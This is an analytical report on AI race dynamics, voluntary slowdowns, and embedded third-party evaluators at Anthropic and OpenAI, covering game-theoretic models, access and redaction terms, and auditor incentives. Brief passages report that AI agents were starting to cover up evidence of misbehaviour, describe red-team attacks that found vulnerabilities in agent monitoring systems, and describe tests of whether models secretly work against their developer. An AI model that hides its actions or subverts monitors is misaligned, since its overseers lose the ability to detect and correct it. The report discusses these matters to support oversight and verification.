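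*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies competing to be early with a very powerful AI. The race starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. A company that speeds up keeps the whole advantage of arriving sooner but shares the added danger with its rivals. In the model with three companies, each accepts another month of delay only if the delay removes about 33 times as much danger as would justify it under a rule that applied to all three.

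| Who sets the pace | Length of the race | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two companies racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five companies racing | 15 months | 81% |
| A common rule for all | 69 months | 6% |

These figures are not forecasts, because the 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and the model assumes that each new company brings its own computing power. The comparison between them is more useful than their exact values. A voluntary pledge to follow the common rule would not last in this model, because each company would gain by speeding up again.

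The model also suggests that safety audits alone may not slow companies down. If every company had to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. But companies would also raise the share they use to make their AI more capable from 50% to 75%, because safer methods would make speed less dangerous. Gan concluded that the White House accord, which requires audits but sets no speed limit, would not slow the race.

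An agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI alone would leave out capable rivals such as Meta and SpaceXAI. Employees' support for coordination also varied between companies. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed the July statement by 28 July, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its AI division. Musk's SpaceXAI was notably absent. But signatures are weak evidence of what a company will do, because Meta's chief scientist signed and Zuckerberg still declined to join a slowdown.

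### Cheating that comes to light too late

In the two-company example, auditors catch a cheat before it gains anything. Real auditors may need months, and what they can check depends on their access. Fudenberg and Koh studied what happens when companies learn of a rival's progress only after a delay, *L*. A company that starts racing in secret has a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) by the time its rival finds out, where *g* is the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed. If *g* is one half, a six-month delay gives the cheat a lead equal to three months of racing.

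How much detection speed matters depends on how dangerous racing is. If racing is not very dangerous, companies will race no matter how quickly they can detect cheating. If it is extremely dangerous, they can keep pacing even when detection is slow. In between, pacing can last only if they detect cheating within a certain time. Embedded evaluators are most useful in this middle range, and Fudenberg and Koh named METR as an organisation that could speed up detection.

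A slowdown may also become harder to maintain the longer it lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes two countries that agree to pause while one is six months ahead. Keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, cheating successfully is worth 3.2, and racing is worth 1.0. The calculation from the two-company example gives (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), so inspectors must catch about 32% of cheats in time.

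But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so the country behind would need 12 months to catch up if it started a secret programme on the first day, but less than six if it waited two years. Inspectors therefore have to work faster as the pause goes on, which costs more, and after about 19 months the inspections cost more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of inspections extends the agreement to about 32 months, while doubling it means the countries never agree.

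Gan chose these values for illustration, so the dates mean little, but the mechanism applies wherever computing power keeps growing. The problem is worse for close rivals. A country that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The leading American companies are probably closer to this case than the United States and China are.

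Deterring cheating is also easier than preventing it. With inspections just strong enough to make cheating unprofitable, a country that cheats anyway still succeeds 68% of the time. That may be acceptable if cheating only wins some customers, but not if it might cause a catastrophe. Public safety could therefore require much better detection than companies need to trust one another.

Accurate information about a rival can cause trouble near the end of a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a company or country that learns its rival is about to win and releases an unsafe model first. The paper proposes sharing the winner's prize to make finishing second less disastrous. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly warns that agreements between states become unstable if they rely on verification alone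 and one side believes the other could suddenly quit and gain a large head start. The most stable agreement would give the first side to quit the smallest advantage.

### How far ahead the leaders are

The size of these risks depends on how close the competitors are. In November, Amodei estimated that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Published test scores are consistent with a close race. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, with 65 points in late November 2026. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, and OpenAI, Google and Meta scored in between. These scores cover only public models, so a company could have a larger lead in models it has not released.

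Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models vary more:

| Source of estimate | Date | Chinese models' gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla | September 2026 | 3 to 6 months, for open-weight models |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | October 2026 | 3% on the LiveBench test |
| Epoch AI | Reported in November 2026 | 6 to 7 months, comparing GLM 5.3 with Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Tom's Hardware | November 2026 | Up to 9 months |

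The estimates in months put the American lead at roughly half a year, perhaps somewhat more. They are more useful for judging a slowdown than Bloomberg Intelligence's figure, because a gap in scores on one test does not show how long a company needs to close it. Bloomberg's figure does suggest that the lead is shrinking rapidly. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* reported that the gap had been about 15% early in the year and 9% in May. By September it was 3%, with DeepSeek's best model scoring 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4. Anthropic has since released a stronger model, and only three of the top 15 models on that test were Chinese.

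China has far less computing power than the United States. Anthropic cited an analysis, reported by The Decoder, which projected that Huawei would supply only 4% as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese developers have stayed close to their American rivals partly by renting chips abroad and, according to Anthropic, by smuggling chips and training on the outputs of American models. Anthropic has argued for tighter controls on these practices, so it has a reason to stress China's weakness in chips and its dependence on American technology.

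### The fear of handing China the lead

Many opponents of a slowdown object mainly that China would not slow down too. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, made this argument in 2025 against a proposed ban on superintelligence. It pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, which had just announced a plan to build superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses the objection as a formula. A country's security is its own AI capability minus its rival's capability, multiplied by a number that measures their rivalry. By this definition, a country that pauses while its rival continues becomes less secure. But the formula leaves out disasters that would hurt both countries. When a model includes them, as Fudenberg and Koh's does, racing is not always best.

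Amodei accepts much of the objection. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes him as writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. If no lead is ever considered large enough, the objection would rule out a slowdown however far behind China was. *America First*, an essay in mtslive, argues that the United States might be able to slow down alone, because it would need a deal with China only if China could overtake it.

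A leader that stops may also have more time before its rivals catch up than the size of its lead suggests. Followers learn from the leader's discoveries, so they have less and less to copy once it stops. Nobody has measured how much of a follower's progress comes from copying. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind a leader that has stopped completely needs 12 months to catch up if about four-fifths of the follower's progress comes from copying, and about eight months if half does.

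A lead of six to nine months is long enough for all American developers to delay by several months, but not clearly long enough for the extra "year or two" that Amodei hoped to spend on safety research. A slowdown that long would require China to slow down too, the American lead to grow, or Chinese companies to depend heavily on copying. Slowing progress without halting it would use up the lead less quickly. Amodei wrote that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage.

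Rules that apply only to American companies could make the world less safe. Gan tested a rule that makes researchers work with an older model for a fixed time, much like Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days. It lowered the probability that the leading country would cause a catastrophe from 75% to 68%. But with the other country still racing, the probability that either country would cause one rose from 80% to 87%. The rule slowed the leader late in the race, when models were most dangerous, and let a less careful follower catch up. A short wait would give up less of the lead, but the result is a good reason to seek China's agreement before adopting a long one.

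Amodei ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty, according to AP's *The problem with slowing down AI*. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest, followed by joint testing of models before release. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder, and a full pause hardest. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute thought the cooperation needed for a slowdown was "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world. She suggested that governments instead make AI companies more responsible for the risks they create, or limit the electricity and water available to data centres.

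### Whether the danger justifies slowing down

Others reject a slowdown. Some, like Trump, do not think AI is dangerous enough to need one, and some, like Zuckerberg, expect companies to build safe products without coordinating. If they are right, the race is ordinary competition, and stopping it would deprive people of useful technology for little benefit.

The models support part of this position. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model do not pace themselves when the danger is low. In Gan's model of two countries, lowering the probability of catastrophe in a full-speed race from 75% to 25% makes an agreement so much less valuable that it can hardly last unless inspections become cheaper. A 25% risk would still be enormous, but the countries fail to agree because inspections cost more than the agreement is worth to them.

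*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites survey data from more than 2,700 researchers. Between 38% and 51% of them put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. These are opinions about something that has never happened, so they show that concern is widespread but not how large the danger is.

To reduce danger, a slowdown must also lead to useful safety research. In Gan's models, if safety research made no progress, slowing down would increase the total danger because people would live with each dangerous model for longer. The best reply to the sceptics therefore includes evidence that extra months would produce better safeguards, as Amodei believes they now would.

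Addressing people who are unsure about a slowdown, Mowshowitz argued in thezvi that companies and governments should build the tools for one before deciding whether to use them, because they would have no time to build them in an emergency. This is a strong case for developing ways to verify an agreement, but it does not justify slowing down now.

### The case for stopping altogether

Some critics think pacing is too weak. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. In the institute's polling, 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. A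 year's delay in building a model that could escape human control would help only if researchers had learned to control it by then.

Roussel and colleagues, two of whom are affiliated with the institute, argued that a ban could be in each country's own interest. In their model, two countries choose between pausing and racing, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The outcome depends mainly on how bad each country thinks a catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of winning safely:

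- If the cost of catastrophe seems low, both race, especially when they are nearly level.
- If it seems very high, both pause even without an agreement.
- In between, both may prefer a joint pause but race because neither trusts the other.
- If one country is well ahead, it may pause while the other keeps racing to overtake it.

A total ban can therefore be realistic, but only if governments fear a catastrophe far more than they fear losing. Roussel and colleagues acknowledged that the conditions for this currently look limited, although they thought concern was growing.

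Supporters of pacing reply that a halt is harder to agree on and that a cheat gains more from breaking it, since everyone else has stopped. A halt would also need to last. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause between the United States and China, from 2035 to 2040, with inspectors counting chips and checking data centres. In Gan's example, the agreement fails after about 19 months, or somewhat later if inspections become cheaper or the country behind verifiably does as much safety research as the leader. Supporters of a ban can answer that pacing has a milder form of the same problem, because it also needs rivals to accept limits and inspectors to catch cheats in time. They can add that even if pacing works, companies will still build the models that the ban is meant to prevent.

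## What embedded auditors can see and publish

Auditors can support a slowdown only if they would notice a breach before the company responsible gained much from it. Until 2026 outsiders rarely had enough access for that, because most of them tested models shortly before release. OpenAI has given outside teams early versions of its models since GPT-4, and their tests of GPT-5 covered skills such as hacking and evading human oversight. These testers learn what a model can do, but not when the company began training it or what it is building next.

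Reviewers of company documents have seen more. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerned Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, drew on five passages missing from the report's public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. But METR had to know what to ask, whereas an embedded evaluator can look through internal systems and find things nobody thought to mention.

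### Entering the company

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access close to that of its own staff. They have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic's employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. The evaluators cannot see customers' data, confidential exchanges with lawyers or the models' architecture (the design of their neural networks). Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reported that Anthropic worries architectural details could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic generally tries to share such details, after an internal review, when the stakes justify it.

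The six work apart from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the six are doing. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it makes it harder for METR to compare its findings at Anthropic and OpenAI and work out whether both companies are slowing down.

METR is the only evaluator at the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access. Evaluators at the middle level do not have employee-like access, but they receive more information than those at the lowest and can publish without Anthropic's approval. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is at the lowest level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic has said it would consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the review. In September it had named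 Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, before the two companies had agreed on what Faculty could see.

OpenAI's arrangements, announced on 16 November, are narrower. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the task, these organisations can use some of the same resources as OpenAI's researchers, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

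OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported both her criticism and OpenAI's reply.

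Altman had promised in September to match Anthropic's employee-like access, but these terms do not. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's leaders missed the importance of early warnings. An evaluator who could read the staff's discussions might have seen those warnings, while one who could talk only to approved employees would have needed OpenAI to approve the right people.

### What the auditors test

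Apollo is testing four claims about OpenAI's models:

1. Training did not reward them for subversion, meaning secretly working against their developer.
2. Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. The models have not attempted it while working inside OpenAI.
4. OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

To check the first claim, Apollo can examine training data, checkpoints and records of how OpenAI intervened during training. For the third, it can study behaviour that OpenAI's monitoring systems have flagged. It can also run its own experiments on unreleased OpenAI models.

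ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* described the other assignments. METR will examine alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model earns rewards for good results. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study the calculations inside models during training to find and correct unwanted behaviour. Goodfire will also publish results, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, so its work is closer to a research partnership than an audit.

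Small teams can find vulnerabilities when they have access. METR's *Updates* describes a three-week exercise, published in October, in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research attacked the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee did the same at Anthropic earlier in the year, with a similar result. Neither exercise can show how many vulnerabilities remain.

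### From a finding to a published report

In September Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, cites two people familiar with the talks as saying that as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI privately wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. The report says that Anthropic appeared to have become more flexible with some evaluators by 8 October. It also says the negotiators discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

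Anthropic responded that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions, but it kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports. Reuters' sources were anonymous, but it had also seen a contract of the kind already in use that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

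METR published its own conditions on 14 October, asking for private interviews with employees, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. METR also wrote that month that outside researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including training code, as an employee studying similar questions. In a footnote to its November announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that METR's work there would be less extensive than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

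Anthropic announced its terms the day after METR announced its conditions, and the terms meet METR's condition on openness. METR can publish its assessments of risks, incidents and company practices. Anthropic cannot veto them and can remove only information that falls into narrow categories defined in advance. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR can then say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it does not reveal what they contained.

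A finding by Apollo has to pass more checks. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an employee might tell Apollo that OpenAI has restarted a training run it had promised to pause. If OpenAI will not confirm this and Apollo cannot find other evidence, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and that this limits its conclusions, so readers would not learn that the statement was about a broken promise.

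Companies can also influence a report without removing any findings. Before the August investigation into the Hugging Face break-in was published, OpenAI changed the report's structure, tone and emphasis and took out non-public information, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*. The investigators said their main conclusions were unchanged. The published version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), states that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to those conclusions. A statement like this covers missing facts but not softer wording.

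| Evaluator | What it examines | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Close to that of Anthropic's risk staff | No veto; Anthropic may redact narrow categories |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Limited to the task | Anthropic must approve |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and data; approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI may ask for redactions |
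| METR at OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring in the largest reinforcement learning run | Agreed with OpenAI; narrower than METR's proposal | OpenAI may redact confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | OpenAI may redact confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some public results |

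SecureBio's level of access affects what it can publish. Its rule is to publish its own report alongside the company's where disclosure is appropriate, so that nobody takes its findings out of context. At Anthropic, it needs permission to do this.

### How METR measured research speed at Anthropic

These agreements are too new to have produced much, but METR has already tried to measure the pace of AI progress inside a frontier developer. Four of its researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their assessment on 5 November. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said this project was separate from the embedded evaluators' work and began before they arrived. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of the change came from using AI in research, and whether anything was likely to stop the acceleration.

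METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) noted that Anthropic had earlier reported 1.7. METR's figure of 1.9 was higher because it included newer, unreleased models that outsiders could not have tested.

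The researchers were confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models had not caused the acceleration. They attributed about 80% of the increase in speed to the use of AI, but were very uncertain about that figure. Employees told METR that AI mostly helped human researchers rather than doing research alone.

For these estimates, METR had records of computing use, headcount, code output and spending on AI agents, plus internal test scores and about 15 interviews. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reproduces the list. The interviews excluded some particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information that METR wanted.

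Some of the evidence was weak. In informal polls, employees using the best internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR gave these answers little weight because respondents had put little effort into them, and because a company does not speed up as much as its individual employees do. Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, considered the case in which the rest of an engineer's work is a strict bottleneck, which limits the effect of faster coding. If AI cannot speed up half the work in a project, even instant coding would only double the project's speed.

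METR found nothing that would clearly stop further acceleration in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion and had changed its mind several times about possible obstacles. It also warned that the index covers tasks with checkable answers and may overstate progress on other work.

Outside access let METR correct Anthropic on a question central to the company's own case for slowing down. In an August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). After reading the public and private versions of the report, METR concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

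### What Anthropic removed and why it matters

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The project's terms let Anthropic remove any non-public information, a much broader right than the one it accepted for embedded evaluators in October. METR's overall conclusions depended on hidden evidence, but METR was free to publish them and to say that they did.

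According to the German reprint of METR's text in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together. This makes the redactions more serious, because other experts could otherwise have checked METR's reading of the data and perhaps reached a different conclusion. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

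McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. He defended them in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially valuable and might give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. This is a reasonable argument against full publication, since a report that speeds up Anthropic's rivals would defeat the purpose of pacing. But it does not justify withholding the evidence from everyone outside METR and Anthropic, because a government agency or a congressional committee could read the full report in confidence. Mowshowitz, taking up a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper, urged Congress to subpoena it.

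Auditors can sometimes publish without heavy redaction. In *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions except what the report noted. Information about how to speed up research is probably more valuable to keep secret than information about risks, so auditors of a slowdown can expect more disputes over what they can publish than safety auditors.

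### What checking a slowdown would require

To check a developer's promise about pace, an auditor needs records of when training runs start and finish, how the company uses its computing power, what its staff work on, and how much AI contributes to research. Finding that a model is safe does not show that its developer is slowing down.

Dates are the simplest to check, but companies can work around them. To check Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in pretraining, an evaluator would need both the original schedule and the actual starting date. Otherwise, the company could call an ordinary delay a slowdown. Anthropic could also delay pretraining as promised but use the idle computers to give an existing model more reinforcement learning, so capabilities might keep growing.

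An evaluator could see from computing records how much of the company's computing power went to pretraining, reinforcement learning, experiments, safety work and serving customers, and whether the shares changed during the delay. Staff records would show whether researchers had moved to safety work or to another project that improves capabilities.

Anthropic's other voluntary limit is a 14-day wait before it uses a new model internally to help improve future ones. To check compliance, an evaluator would need to know the day training ended and which models employees and agents used for each kind of work afterwards. The rule would also have to cover late checkpoints, or Anthropic could use a nearly finished model for research before the 14 days began.

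METR's November assessment drew on much of this information. It used data on computing, headcount and AI use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that the assessment dated the completion of three unreleased models to July, August–September and September–October. Anthropic can therefore share such records with outsiders when it chooses. The six embedded evaluators have broad access to internal tools, and the three categories closed to them do not include training dates or computing use, so they could probably check both of Anthropic's voluntary limits. But Anthropic treats details of training and computing power as commercially sensitive, so METR may be able to publish its verdict but not the figures behind it.

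OpenAI's agreements cover less of this. METR and Apollo may learn when particular runs took place, because they will study checkpoints and the largest reinforcement learning run. None of the four organisations is tasked with measuring OpenAI's total computing use, the work its staff do or how much AI contributes to its research. The agreements can therefore produce evidence about whether OpenAI's models are safe enough to continue, but not about whether the company as a whole has slowed down.

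A limit on the speed of progress would be harder to verify than a limit on dates or computing power, even with full access. METR's estimate of 1.9 came with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If Anthropic slowed its progress by a fifth, the true figure would fall to about 1.5, still inside that interval. Even after a year of test scores, METR might not know whether Anthropic had slowed down. Companies would do better to agree on things evaluators can count, such as starting dates, waiting periods and computing use, even though these only indirectly control capabilities.

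Such limits would also make redaction less of a problem. An evaluator has to discuss methods that rivals would like to copy when explaining why research has accelerated, but could confirm in one sentence, without revealing the company's secrets, that a run did not start before an agreed date. Rivals would still have to trust the evaluator.

### Small teams and faster models

Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, argued that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he said they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents while trying to design their own tests. Large banks, which Anthropic uses as its comparison, have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was more positive,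 saying the access Anthropic granted was exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

Krell is right if the task is to examine everything. But the three-week attacks on monitoring systems show that even one or two people can find important faults if they choose a narrow target, and checking a starting date is an even narrower task. Adding evaluators will be difficult in any case. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said the organization struggles to hire enough researchers.

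Occasional audits can also be too slow. METR needed 11 weeks to assess Anthropic's acceleration, long enough for five full 14-day waiting periods. By the time a study of that length reported a breach, the company might already have used the new model to improve its successor. Permanent evaluators could notice a breach within days if someone is watching the right records. Apollo's four months at OpenAI will leave a gap unless OpenAI renews the arrangement.

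The evaluators' methods also lag behind the models. During the August investigation at OpenAI, three researchers had six days on site and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of the three, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. He also said the field lacked good ways to understand what many agents are doing when they work together. With more time, evaluators could review more of the material themselves, but they would still lack those methods.

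Checking a company's pace of AI development depends less on new science, because an evaluator can compare computing records with a promised limit without understanding how a model works. But the records have to be accurate. METR warned in October that AI agents were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and said companies should protect the tools that record agents' actions as carefully as their most important security systems. At a company where AI writes most of the code, evaluators may need some records that the company's own agents cannot change, such as electricity use or logs kept on separate machines.

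## Who chooses and pays the auditors

Evaluators who can read every record may still write a lenient report if their income or careers depend on the company they are checking. Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own evaluators, and Reuters reported in October 2026 that experts were concerned about this. Under the White House accord, each of the six signatories will also hire its own outside auditor.

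A company can influence its auditor in several ways. It can choose one it expects to be friendly and replace one that isn't. If it pays the auditor, a harsh report puts future fees at risk. It also controls access to its unreleased models, which may matter more than money to an auditor that needs to see them. And it may hire the auditor's staff, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with it. These pressures can affect a report without anyone lying, because an auditor can ask narrower questions or use milder wording.

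An auditor can have a strong financial incentive to soften an unfavourable report. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of 1 unit a year from a client and expects to keep that client for five years. If an unfavourable report raises the chance of losing the client by 30 percentage points, it reduces the auditor's expected profit by 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 units. If being caught softening the report would cost the auditor 10 units in lost business elsewhere, softening it is more profitable whenever the chance of discovery is below 1.5/10, or 15%. For AI auditors that chance may well be low, since outsiders rarely see the evidence behind a report. Reforms can help by reducing the profit auditors lose when they report honestly or by making discovery more likely.

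### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that such reforms work comes from factories. Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state regulator, and many of them hire and pay a private firm to do it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 of these plants. In each of two industrial regions, they chose half the plants at random and changed four things about their audits:

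- Each plant had to use an auditor drawn at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random sample of the readings, and auditors knew that the chance of a repeat was 20%.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit, often only just below it. The new system cut that rate by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully at the plants that neither chose nor paid them. This suggests that the false reports came from the auditors' incentives rather than from a few dishonest firms.

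The plants' average emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. Accurate reports posed the greatest risk to those plants, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of each one. They found some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. The old system already limited an audit firm to three years in a row at the same plant and required auditors to renew their certificates every two years. Auditors who filed inaccurate reports also risked being struck off. Yet plants could reportedly buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300, less than the measurements usually cost, so some auditors probably did not take them all.

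How far the result carries over to AI depends on what the auditor is checking. A second team can repeat a pollution reading and compare it with a legal limit. It can verify the starting date of a training run, or the share of computing power a company spends on pretraining, in much the same way. A judgement about whether a model would secretly work against its developer is harder to verify this way, because two competent teams might honestly disagree. Gujarat's method is therefore better suited to checking a promise about pace than whether a model is safe. The method also relied on a regulator that punished violations, whereas the White House accord has no legal penalties.

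### METR's money and its ties to Anthropic

Critics say the AI evaluators are already too close to the companies. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* claimed that METR receives money from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. It also noted that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario Amodei's sister.

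METR's *Holden Karnofsky*, a page on its own website, discloses the marriage and adds that Karnofsky has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife. The page also discloses a link that the magazine missed. Karnofsky was once an unpaid adviser to METR, which evaluates both developers, though he is no longer affiliated with it.

The claim about money is harder to support, because the documents show past funding for METR's former parent organisation but not current funding for METR. METR began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and separated from it in December 2023. Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)* (2022) records a grant of $1.25 million over two years that Open Philanthropy recommended for the centre, and Open Philanthropy lists another of $265,000. Both were for general support, so some of the money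 may have paid for the evaluation team. METR does not name Open Philanthropy among its current donors, but its list ends with "many others", which could include Open Philanthropy.

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian software entrepreneur who led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021, is a better example of a financial link. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* lists a 2025 grant from Tallinn to METR of up to $548,000, including matching funds. That page is a less reliable source than METR's own, though METR confirms that it has received money on the recommendation of the fund that the grant passed through. But the grant is less than 1% of the roughly $71 million in commitments that METR raised in six months of 2026, so losing it would hardly threaten the organisation.

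METR takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers. Its rule on employee donations used to be looser. Barnes wrote in an undated post in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to donations from individual employees, except senior decision-makers, as long as these donations made up less than half of its funding.

Barnes also said that METR still depends on AI companies in two ways. They let it use their models for free, in some cases for general research as well as evaluations. It also has to recruit people who might otherwise work for those companies, so an evaluator may be judging a past or future employer. Anthropic can therefore put pressure on METR without paying it, by reducing its access to models.

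METR's published findings are some evidence that it resists such pressure. It reported in November that Anthropic had understated how much its research was speeding up. But Anthropic's case for pacing depends on research speeding up rapidly, so that criticism hurt the company less than a broken safety promise would have. Reporting that Anthropic had secretly broken its own 14-day rule would be a harder test of METR's independence.

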